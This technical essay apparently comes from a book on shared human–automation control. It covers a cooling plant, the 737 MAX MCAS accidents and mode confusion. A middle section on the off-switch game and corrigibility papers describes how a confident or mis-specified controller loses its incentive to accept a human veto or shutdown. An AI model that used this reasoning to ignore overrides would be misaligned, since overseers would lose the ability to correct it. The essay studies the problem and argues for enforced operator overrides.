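The weakness of switching, a sudden jump in the setpoint, is the easiest to fix. The new party can start from the current value and move gradually to its own. At 0.1 °C a minute, for example, a 1.5 °C change would take 15 minutes. In an emergency, though, the operator needs the new command to take effect immediately.

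When the controller's setpoint is limited to a range, the interface should show both the setpoint the controller requested and the one in use. If the controller has requested 8.0 °C all afternoon while the range holds the setpoint at 7.0 °C, either the range is out of date or the process model is wrong, and the operator can only investigate if they can see the difference. The plant's own safety limits still apply to both the operator and the controller.

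### When an average makes sense

The blending rule has a precise justification. Suppose each party's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between its request and the actual command. The total, weighted by each party's share, is:

> total cost = α(u − u_A)² + (1 − α)(u − u_H)²

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so α(u − u_A) + (1 − α)(u − u_H) = 0. Solving for u gives the blending rule. The average is therefore the best compromise if a command halfway between two requests is about half as far from what each party needs as the other party's request is.

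In continuous guidance, a command between the two requested is often acceptable. When a driver and a lane-keeping system both steer towards the middle of the lane by slightly different amounts, any angle between the two is reasonable. Each command also lasts only a fraction of a second, so the driver can feel the result and correct it.

Averaging the two requests does not work when the parties have incompatible plans. If the driver plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the system plans to pass it on the right, the average path hits the obstacle. In the cooling plant, the operator may want 6.5 °C to store some cooling before a compressor stops for maintenance, while the controller, which has no information about the maintenance, requests 8.0 °C to save energy. At 7.25 °C, the plant stores less cooling than the operator needs and uses more energy than the controller's plan allows. Some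 choices, such as whether to start a compressor, cannot be averaged.

Blending can also take the final decision away from the operator. If the controller requests 8.0 °C and the two requests are weighted equally (α = 0.5), the operator would have to enter 5.0 °C to get 6.5 °C, which is below the plant's limit of 6 °C. The lowest permitted entry gives 7.0 °C, so the operator cannot get the desired setpoint. An operator who learns to exaggerate also distorts the preference model, which would record a preference for very cold water. Because the setpoint the plant actually used can differ from both requests, the process model has to train on that setpoint.

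### Letting the controller's share depend on confidence

The controller's share can vary. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that raise α when they are more confident about what the person intends, and others that adjust it for safety, such as by the distance to an obstacle. In one study they cite, Jain and Argall used confidence in this way for a robot arm that people controlled with a joystick or by sipping and puffing air through a tube.

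The cooling plant could use the method for a valve that the operator adjusts by hand. Suppose the operator is opening a valve on a standby loop, either to cool the loop or to flush dirt out of it, and the controller initially considers both equally likely. The operator then opens the loop's temperature trend. In past records, operators did this in 80% of coolings and 20% of flushings. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of cooling:

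> (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The designers might give the controller no share up to 60% confidence, and let its share rise steadily to one half at 100%:

> α = 0.5 × (confidence − 0.6) ÷ 0.4

At 80% confidence, α is 0.25. If the operator sets the valve to 40% open and the controller calculates that cooling needs 50%, the valve opens to 42.5%. If the operator then opens the drain page, which past operators did in 20% of coolings and 80% of flushings, the probability of cooling falls back to 50%. The controller's share becomes zero, and the valve moves to the 40% the operator requested.

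The method depends on accurate confidence estimates. Farhadi and colleagues note that poor inference produces frustrating conflicts between what the person intends and what the machine does, and that frequent unexplained interference reduces trust. Engineers can check the estimates against records. The controller should have been right in about 80% of the cases in which it was 80% confident. If it was right in only 60% of them, it has been taking too large a share of control. Engineers need to repeat the check after each retraining.

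Even when the controller's confidence about the goal is well founded, its command may be wrong. The controller may correctly infer that the operator is cooling the standby loop and still choose a bad valve position because its process model is out of date. When α changes, the same hand movement by the operator also has different effects at different times, so the interface has to display the controller's current share, just as it displays the active mode.

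For the cooling plant's main setpoint, limits are better in routine operation, with exclusive switching when the operator takes control. Blending is best kept for manual adjustments like the valve, where the operator sees the effect within seconds and can correct it. The operator also needs a way to set α to zero at once, without waiting for the controller's confidence to fall.

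## Letting the operator reject a component or override the controller

Setting the controller's share to zero stops it from influencing one valve. An operator may instead want to reject a single proposal, or override every automatic command in the plant. O'Hara and Higgins describe operators as the last line of defence when automation degrades or fails. Their ability to intervene depends on what the interface lets them refuse, how quickly, and for how long.

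### Five sizes of refusal

The cooling plant could offer these refusals, from smallest to largest. The times and limits are invented.

| Refusal | Operator's actions | What keeps running | How long it lasts | What happens to the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismiss a proposal** | One key press | Everything | 30 minutes, or until the cooling load changes by 10% | The setpoint stays where it was |
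| **Pin a value or page** | Two: choose it, then pin it | Everything else | Until the operator unpins it, with a reminder after four hours | A pinned setpoint applies at once, and the controller moves away from it gradually after unpinning |
| **Switch off one component** | Two: choose it, then confirm | All other components | Until the operator switches it on again | The last page or setpoint stays in place |
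| **Return to *advise*** | One key press | Everything, but the controller can only propose setpoints | Until the operator selects another mode | The last setpoint stays in force |
| **Take full manual control** | One press of a covered key | Instruments, alarms and safety limits | Until the operator returns each valve and compressor to automatic control | Every valve and compressor holds its present position or speed |

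Rejecting more of what the controller does should not take more key presses, because operators need the larger rejections when time is short. Switching off one component needs a confirmation, since an operator could do it by accident and not notice for hours. An accidental switch to full manual control is obvious, so a cover over the key is enough protection.

A dismissal needs to last for a set time because the controller makes a new proposal every five minutes. Otherwise, an operator who refused 8 °C might have to refuse it twelve times in an hour. The controller can reasonably repeat the proposal after a large change in the cooling load, because that is new evidence. In *act alone*, where the controller has already changed the setpoint, the same key should restore the previous one.

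If an operator pins a setpoint and the pin expires by itself, the controller regains control of the setpoint, possibly while the operator is busy elsewhere. If the pin never expires, a setpoint pinned before a compressor repair may still be in force a week after the repair. Reminding the operator about the pin avoids both problems, provided that the pin stays in place if nobody responds.

Under full manual control, the operator sets the valves and compressors directly, using the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade, whereas in *advise* the ordinary controllers still hold the water at the operator's setpoint. Full manual control is the right choice when the ordinary controllers have failed, but a poor one when the only problem is an unwelcome proposal.

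### Passing control without a jump

When an operator takes over a valve, the manual command should start from the valve's current position. To ensure this, the software keeps copying the valve's position into the manual command while the automation is in control. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

Handing the valve back is harder, because an ordinary controller has a memory. A common type calculates:

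> valve opening = gain × error + accumulated correction

The accumulated correction grows for as long as the error lasts. Suppose an operator has set a valve to 40% open by hand and the water is 0.5 °C too warm. With a gain of 20 percentage points per degree, the first term is 10. If the accumulated correction is still 55 from before the takeover, the valve will jump to 65% when the controller resumes control. The software should set the accumulated correction to 30 at that moment, so that the total is 40% and the valve moves smoothly from there. It should also stop accumulating while the operator has control. Otherwise, a controller that adds one point a minute would build up another 60 points in an hour.

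The gradual change of setpoint described in the previous section serves the same purpose for the learning controller. The controller should also return in *act with consent*, whatever mode it was in before, so that the operator sees its first proposal before anything changes.

Even when the transfer is smooth, the operator may take over a process that is out of balance. The valve may stay at 40% while the water is already warming quickly. The takeover display should therefore show each important variable's present value and where it is heading.

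### Automation that resumed after pilots countered it

The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that ended by itself. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) followed fixed rules and did not learn. Boeing introduced it because the aircraft's new engines tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to lower the nose.

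The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabilizer with the trim switches on their control wheels, but releasing the switches reset the system. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

The report describes three flights on which a sensor wrongly showed a high angle. On the first, a Lion Air crew countered several nose-down movements and then used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that drove the stabilizer. When the captain moved the switches back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut out the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

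A different crew flew the same aircraft next, as Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018. Over the last six minutes, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times. The pilots countered the movements with their trim switches, but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already out of trim and its nose tended to drop. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two short trim inputs by the pilots, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. All 157 people on board died. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia,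 2019*, a summary of the official report, the crew found it increasingly difficult and eventually impossible to oppose MCAS with the control columns or electric trim.

US rules require that pilots be able to initially counter such a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or its failed part, or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. The MAX offered both options, but each had a serious flaw. The trim switches overrode the system for only five seconds, and the cutout switches disabled a control the pilots needed along with the component they were rejecting.

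Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and act immediately. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault. Its test pilots therefore did not experience the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the fault produced on the real flights. The three crews on those flights responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB stressed that it was addressing these assumptions and not analysing the pilots' actions.

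The automatic reset was one of seven issues that the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, listed in its preliminary review of the aircraft. Others were the reliance on a single sensor and the maintenance of those sensors, so the accidents cannot show what the reset alone would have done. Boeing's changes address several of these weaknesses:

- The software uses both sensors and safeguards against activation by a faulty one.
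- MCAS activates only once each time the sensors detect a high angle, and cannot activate again until the angle has returned to a low value.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column. Previously, each activation added a fixed movement, wherever the stabilizer already was.
- Separate monitors detect and shut down erroneous stabilizer commands, so safety after that kind of failure no longer depends on how quickly the pilots react.

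*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* quotes the FAA's final review of November 2020, in which the agency concluded that Boeing's changes effectively mitigated the safety issues.

The same mistake could happen more slowly in the cooling plant. An operator might change the setpoint from 8 °C to 6.5 °C, only for the controller to restore 8 °C five minutes later. With a faulty load sensor, this could continue all afternoon. An override of the setpoint should therefore last until the operator ends it. The designers should also limit the total change since an operator last approved a setpoint, because a limit on the size of each change alone would still allow six changes of 0.5 °C to move the setpoint from 6 to 9 °C within half an hour. The keypad for typing setpoints must still work when the controller is switched off.

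### Why a controller should accept a veto

MCAS resumed because its rules did not treat the pilots' action as evidence that something was wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that pursues a person's interests has a reason to treat a veto as such evidence. The robot in the paper's model can act without asking, announce its planned action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both aim for the outcome that is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action is.

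Suppose that the cooling plant's controller wants to raise the setpoint. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the change is worth +10 and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Leaving the setpoint alone is worth 0. If the controller acts alone, the average value is:

> 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

A perfect operator would allow the good changes and stop the bad ones, which raises the average to 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the operator wrongly stops good changes and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate, *e*, the average value of deferring is:

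> 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is better when 6 − 10*e* is greater than 2, that is, when *e* is below 0.4. If the operator errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. If the operator chooses by coin toss, it is worth 1, so the controller would do better to act alone. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly simplifies the game to which of two actions the human prefers and how likely the human is to choose rationally.

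The threshold falls as the controller becomes more confident. If good and bad outcomes are equally large and the controller is 95% sure that a change is good, deferring is better only if the operator errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a large off switch. When the controller is completely certain, the threshold is zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

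The original paper proves that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. For an imperfect human, and for beliefs that follow a normal distribution, it derives:

> gain from deferring = variance of the robot's belief × human's sensitivity − |expected value of the action| × chance that the human overrules the robot

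Sensitivity is how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the human's decisions were random.

In this version, people err less when more is at stake. The chance that they allow an action worth *U* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where e is the mathematical constant here and β measures how erratic they are. With β at 5, an operator misjudges a change worth +10 or −10 in 12% of cases, but one worth +1 or −1 in 45%. If the controller is 60% confident that a change is beneficial, it should ask the operator about the larger change but make the smaller one by itself.

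Exaggerating a controller's uncertainty is not enough to make it safer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens a robot's incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces, more sharply when it has many possible actions. The cooling plant's controller would refer clearly justified changes to the operator.

### What the veto argument assumes

A controller with a wrong model can calculate correctly and still reject a veto it should accept. If it assigns a 95% probability to a change being good when the true figure is 60%, it will bypass an operator who errs 20% of the time. Its average payoff is then 2, when deferring would have given 4. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which errors in the modelled reward remove all incentive to follow a shutdown command. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the kind of model the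 off-switch game comes from.) Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the available code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

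| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy, even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same result as the assistant.

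Better information does not reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more, or allowing a limited message between the human and the assistant, can make the best policy defer less often. If the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, however, the human can safely make every decision. A consent request in the cooling plant should therefore show the readings behind the proposal, since a short summary may leave out the one that matters. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a preference-learning agent will obey shutdown requests under similarly demanding conditions: the agent must know what the human observes, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

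The original game has no penalty for asking, and Garber and colleagues cite later work showing that the game's main results depend on this. If each request takes up attention worth 1 point to the cooling plant's operator, deferring is worth 5 − 10*e* and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The game also covers a single decision, whereas the controller makes 288 proposals a day. An operator who errs in 10% of cases at the start of a shift may err far more often after the fiftieth request. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves the effects of repetition for later work.

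These objections concern when a controller should ask. Once an operator has refused, the controller should not be able to weigh the refusal against its own confidence. A small fixed program can sit between the learning controller and the ordinary controllers. If the operator has overridden the setpoint, the program passes on the operator's value instead of the learning controller's. Engineers can test such a program exhaustively, and retraining does not change it. This design follows Carey's suggestion and still works when the process model is wrong.

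The controller can obey a shutdown request immediately even if some machines stop later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirement to obey depend on circumstances, since different responses to a shutdown request may be desirable in different situations. In the cooling plant, when a compressor stops, its water pump may need to run for a few more minutes so that the water left inside does not freeze. The designers should write that sequence into the fixed program, and the learning controller should not be able to lengthen it.

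### Whether an available override will be used

An operator who is looking elsewhere will not use a veto, even one that always works. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, allow for this in a model called Flip-Team. One party has control at a time, and both try to keep a shared total cost low. The machine can take control from the human only if both agree. When the machine has control, a handover that both request always succeeds, but an override by the human alone succeeds with probability *p*.

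Let *v* be the future cost that human control would save, *h* the human's switching cost and *a* the machine's. The model charges *h* for distraction and effort, and charges *a* only when the machine requests a handover. With the machine in control, the three useful options save:

> leave the machine in control: 0
>
> override: *p* × *v* − *h*
>
> agreed handover: *v* − *h* − *a*

An override is better than doing nothing if *v* is above *h*/*p*, and better than an agreed handover if *v* is below *a*/(1 − *p*). Both can be true only if *p* is at least:

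> *p*\* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*)

In the paper's example, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, so *p*\* is 0.6. With *p* at 0.7, an override is the best option when human control would save between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is best above 0.67. With *p* at 0.4, an override is never the best option.

Banik and Hovakimyan interpret *p*\* as the lowest propensity to override at which human intervention is worth its cost. The calculation supports a narrower reading, because an agreed handover can still be worthwhile below *p*\*. If operators are unlikely to step in, the controller should ask them to. The researchers explain their switching rule as leaving the machine in control whenever the saving is below *h*/*p*, which is 0.75 when *p* is 0.4. This explanation overlooks the agreed handover, which would be the lower-cost choice at a saving of 0.6 because the two switching costs total 0.5.

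The meaning of *p* is unsettled too. The paper defines it as the likelihood that the human will intervene. A companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, given delays and other obstacles in the interface. The second definition fits the formula better, since the human incurs *h* even when the override fails. The difference matters to a designer because an alert may help an inattentive operator but won't fix a slow button.

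The researchers tested the model by simulating a small drone that had to descend to a target height in three seconds. The simulated human controlled it quickly at a high cost in effort, and the automation more slowly and cheaply. They set *p* at 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end. Averages over 1,000 runs gave these results:

| Strategy | Total cost | Changes of control | Time under human control |
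|---|---|---|---|
| **Flip-Team** | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| **Always human** | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| **Always autonomous** | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| **Human takes over when the error is large** | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the automation always in control. The paper's conclusion reports savings of 35% and 47%, which its table does not support. The paper also reports the time under human control as 59% in the text but 56% in the table.

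The last row is the most useful result for the cooling plant. Changing control whenever the error crossed a threshold had a higher cost than never changing it, which is a reason not to hand the operator the setpoint every time the water is 1 °C too warm. However, the result comes from a simulation of one simple task with no human participants, and Flip-Team had the advantage of knowing *p* in advance. The model's switching costs also shrink to zero as the drone reaches its target, whereas taking over a quiet plant still requires some of the operator's attention.

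### When nobody overrides

In a real plant, designers would have to estimate *p* from behaviour. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest an average that gives recent moments more weight:

> new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the human overrode, 0 if not)

Suppose the cooling plant's estimate is 0.6, with λ at 0.9 and one update every five minutes. After ten updates without an override, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.21. The plant would then treat the operator as unlikely to intervene and might raise an alert, even if all ten setpoints were good and the operator had checked every one.

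An operator who doesn't override the controller, like one who accepts a proposal, may agree with it or may not be paying attention. Counting only the occasions when an override was needed makes the estimate more informative, but engineers can usually judge that need only afterwards. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that an operator who overrides very often may need more trust in the automation, but frequent overrides may equally mean that the process model is wrong.

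There is little field evidence on how often operators override a controller, and the counts come from very different situations. Operators of the Japanese distillation column never took over manually in 35 days, which is encouraging about the controller but doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad valve setting. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, but doing so never removed the cause.

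Whether overriding helps depends on the kind of override and its timing. One Lion Air crew disconnected the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The crew on the next flight had the same sensor fault, left the motor connected, and crashed. Three flights with one type of fault are not enough to estimate how often overriding succeeds. People also override automation that is working correctly, as operators did at Three Mile Island when they cut back the emergency cooling.

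A plant can at least check its own records, but whether overrides helped depends on which decisions they stopped and how much harm a bad decision does. Suppose engineers review 200 of the cooling controller's decisions and find that 190 were good and 10 were bad. Operators overrode 10 of the 200, but only 4 of those overrides stopped a bad decision, and the other 6 stopped good ones. If a good decision is worth 10, a bad one −10 and an overridden one 0, the overrides reduced the total from 1,800 to 1,780. If a bad decision is worth −50 instead, they raised it from 1,400 to 1,540.

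The 10 decisions that never took full effect are the hardest to judge. The controller's process model can estimate what would have happened, but operators may have overridden the controller because they doubted that model. An engineer who did not train the controller should judge these cases, using a separate plant simulation if there is one, and should mark a case as unknown when the evidence is inconclusive.

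## Showing which mode is active and preventing mode confusion

In the cooling plant, the operator uses the same dismiss key to reject a proposed setpoint in *act with consent* and to reverse one already in force in *act alone*. An operator who is wrong about the mode can press the key and get a result they didn't intend, or ignore what they think is a proposal and find that it has taken effect.

In an article on airline cockpits, Rosenkrans (2008) quotes a definition of mode confusion that covers two problems. The crew may be wrong about which mode the automation is in, which is the usual meaning of the term, or they may not fully understand how it behaves in a certain mode. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operators did not expect. Mode confusion often leads to one, but so can an unnoticed sensor fault.

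### How belief and mode come apart

In *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, Silva and Hansman (2016) call it "divergence" when an operator's assumption about a system's state differs from the actual state enough to affect the outcome. They examined 11 accidents that involved mode confusion. In eight, the confusion concerned the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. In the other three, it concerned other automation, and the crews flew controllable aircraft into the ground.

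If belief and mode match at first, they can come apart in three ways.

- *Missed change*: the automation changes mode and the operator's belief does not. On a Boeing 737-300, the autopilot can hold a chosen rate of climb. If this drives the airspeed out of its target range, the autopilot switches itself to another mode, and the rate of climb may change dramatically.
- *Imagined change*: the operator's belief changes and the automation does not. One crew expected their aircraft to begin its descent at the point shown on the display, but it stayed in cruise. They had levelled off at 29,000 feet without correcting the planned 31,000 feet in the flight computer. Before they began the descent themselves, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots.
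- *Crossed change*: both change, to different modes. A crew levelling off at 27,000 feet set a new altitude of 24,000 feet and expected to descend. The autopilot abandoned the level-off and kept climbing.

The 737 examples come from Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, and the level-off from Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*. Neither team classified its examples this way, so matching them to the three divergences is an interpretation.

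The boundary between a correct and an incorrect belief is not always sharp. In the master's thesis *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, van den Eijkel (2023) points out that a crew may notice an engine failure without ever learning its cause. Similarly, an operator in the cooling plant may know that the controller has changed something but not which mode it is in.

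### What airline pilots reported and did

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. Of those, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it had modes or features they did not understand. Among pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 51% reported such gaps in understanding, compared with 25% of those with more. The response rate was low, and pilots who had had trouble may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents they described are more informative than the percentages. These included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilot had not commanded and 38 about how the computer calculated and flew climbs and descents.

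The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft on a simulator. The crews mastered routine operations quickly, but in later sessions they still had trouble tracking uncommanded mode changes. Pilots could often describe how the automation behaved in an ordinary take-off, but had difficulty applying that knowledge to an aborted one.

In a third study, designed to expose these gaps, Sarter and Woods had twenty experienced pilots fly a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. At one point, air traffic control took the pilots off their programmed route, and they had to meet the autopilot's conditions for rejoining it. At another, the researchers asked them whether a new speed entered for the cruise would carry over to the descent. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the experiment revealed problems that could affect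 them in unusual situations when time was short.

Mode errors and surprises still occurred with more advanced automation. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports them in a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene too late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that the system's greater autonomy and the closer links between its parts might be responsible. In the cooling plant, *act alone* would therefore be the most worrying mode, because a setpoint can take effect without any action by the operator.

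Later work tested understanding more directly. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to each explain three of five events in which working automation had surprised a crew. They could use 178 of the questionnaires.

| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| **Aircraft overshoots the radio beam leading to the runway** | 83% |
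| **Aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot sets a lower altitude** | 49% |
| **Aircraft does not turn straight after take-off** | 48% |
| **Aircraft does not join the approach to a new runway** | 29% |
| **Aircraft misses altitude limits on a programmed descent** | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but those figures are numbers of pilots. Pilots did best when the automation was handling a problem that also arises when flying by hand, and worst when the explanation depended on data stored inside the flight computer. Neither flying experience nor the source of their training predicted how well they did. More experienced pilots had reported fewer gaps in the earlier survey, but it measured how much pilots thought they understood, so experience may increase confidence more than understanding.

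Estimates of how often mode confusion contributes to incidents depend on the records used. MITRE quotes an analysis in which poor mode awareness was a factor in 6% of incident reports. That figure may be too low, because people cannot easily report something they were unaware of. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that poor interaction with automatic flight systems helped cause 20% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. That figure also includes unfamiliarity with the automation, and the task force looked only at serious events. Neither figure measures how often crews lose track of a mode on ordinary flights.

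### When a surprise is most likely

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its operators have gaps in their knowledge of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions could easily occur in the cooling plant. The controller needs no instruction in *act alone* mode, retraining can make the operator's knowledge of it out of date, and a small mode label gives little feedback.

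They also found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the behaviour of the aircraft, not from the displays. This is worse in a process plant because the process responds slowly. If the controller raises the setpoint without the operator noticing, the water may take a quarter of an hour to show it. Lützhöft and Dekker, in *On Your Watch*, similarly argue from the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* that automation delays the consequences of error.

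### Checking a cruise control on paper

Designers can look for possible mode confusion before anyone uses a system. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, illustrate the problem with an incident in Degani's car. On a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit, he lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast to a junction. The cruise control took over again when the car slowed to just below 40 mph. The car jolted forward, and he lost control as it sped into the junction, which was empty.

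The machine has five states:

- *off*;
- *on*, with no speed set;
- *stored*, with a speed in memory after the driver has braked;
- *overridden*, while the driver holds a higher speed with the accelerator;
- *active*, when the cruise control holds the speed.

The driver causes every change between these states except one. When the car slows to the set speed, the machine moves from *overridden* to *active* by itself.

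Andre and Degani compared the machine's states with what the controls showed. A fuller check adds the driver's belief:

1. Draw the machine's states and the inputs or events that move it from one to another.
2. Draw the states the driver believes in, with the effect the driver expects from each input.
3. Start from a pair in which the two agree. Apply every possible input, automatic change and lapse of memory, and list each pair this can lead to.
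4. For each of these reachable pairs, compare the effect the driver expects with what the machine will do.

Three of the reachable pairs explain the incident.

| What has happened | Machine | Driver's belief | Expected effect of releasing the accelerator | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver switches the cruise control on but sets no speed** | On | Manual control | Car keeps slowing | Car keeps slowing |
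| **Driver sets 40 mph, then accelerates** | Overridden | Overridden | Car slows to 40 mph and holds it | Car slows to 40 mph and holds it |
| **Driver forgets the cruise control** | Overridden | Manual control | Car keeps slowing | Car slows to 40 mph and holds it |

When the driver forgets, only his belief changes, not the machine's state, so this is an imagined change. The controls looked the same whether the machine was *on* or *overridden*, and no light showed that the cruise control was engaged. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly would have had to remember what he had done ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani argue that people should be able to read a machine's state from a display without relying on memory. A light showing "Cruise 40" would have met that requirement.

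### When the display leaves out the deciding fact

The crew who kept climbing past 27,000 feet had a display that correctly showed the autopilot's mode. As an aircraft nears its chosen altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to *capture* mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off. If a pilot sets a new altitude during *capture*, the effect depends on the altitude at which *capture* began.

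In an example from Degani and Heymann, an aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet, *capture* begins at 7,000, and at 8,500 air traffic control tells the pilot to descend. If the pilot sets 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the pilot sets 6,000 feet, which is below the point where *capture* began, the autopilot abandons the manoeuvre and keeps climbing indefinitely. In the real incident, the crew noticed nothing until an air traffic controller asked for their altitude. They were at 28,500 feet and should have been descending to 24,000.

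According to Degani and Heymann, pilots' manuals and training did not mention this rule. Training alone would not have solved the problem, because the starting altitude varied from climb to climb and the display did not record it. A pilot would have had to note the passing altitude at the moment the mode changed. Degani and Heymann therefore concluded that the interface had to change, for example by indicating whether the aircraft would level off at the new altitude.

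They describe the rule as practically unknown, but about half the pilots in the study by Mauro and colleagues gave only acceptable explanations for a similar event. Those pilots already knew from the questionnaire what the aircraft did, whereas in flight they would have had to predict it.

Degani and Heymann show that an interface's simplified description of the machine is adequate if it distinguishes all the outcomes that matter for the task. The cooling plant's operator needs to know whether an unanswered proposal will change the setpoint, but does not need to see the process model's weights.

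### The cooling plant after ten acceptances

Suppose the cooling plant's designers let the controller move from *act with consent* to *act alone* after the operator has accepted ten proposals in a row. A refusal or an unanswered proposal resets the count to zero. The rule gives the controller some authority over its own mode, which until now only the operator could change. It also treats acceptance as a sign of trust, although the operator may not have checked the proposals.

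The machine's side of the check has 12 states: one for *advise*, ten for *act with consent* (one for each count from zero to nine), and one for *act alone*. The operator can believe the controller is in any of the three modes, so there are 36 possible pairs of machine state and operator belief. The check starts in *act with consent* with a count of zero, and the operator correctly believes that the controller needs consent.

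With a proposal every five minutes, ten acceptances take 45 minutes from first to last. Each key press approves one setpoint, but the tenth also gives up the operator's right to approve the next one. An operator who does not know this rule or misses the notice will not realize that the mode has changed.

An operator who knows the rule can still be wrong about which mode is active if the screen does not show the count. Suppose the controller begins to act alone after ten acceptances, and one operator accepts six proposals before handing over to the next shift. The new operator starts counting from zero, so when the controller begins to act alone after four more acceptances, the operator still expects six more requests.

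The check also detects the other two divergences. In the crossed change, the plant is assumed to have a single mode key that cycles through *advise*, *act with consent* and *act alone*, in that order.

| Divergence | Actual mode | Operator's belief | How it happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed change** | *Act alone* | *Act with consent* | The operator accepts the tenth proposal and misses the notice | The operator ignores a proposal to keep 7 °C, but the setpoint rises to 8 °C |
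| **Imagined change** | *Act with consent* | *Act alone* | The operator counts ten acceptances, but one came too late and the count restarted | The operator leaves the controller to lower the setpoint, and nothing happens |
| **Crossed change** | *Advise* | *Act alone* | The operator accepts the tenth proposal, then presses the mode key once to select *act alone* | The controller has already moved on, so the key takes it back to *advise* |

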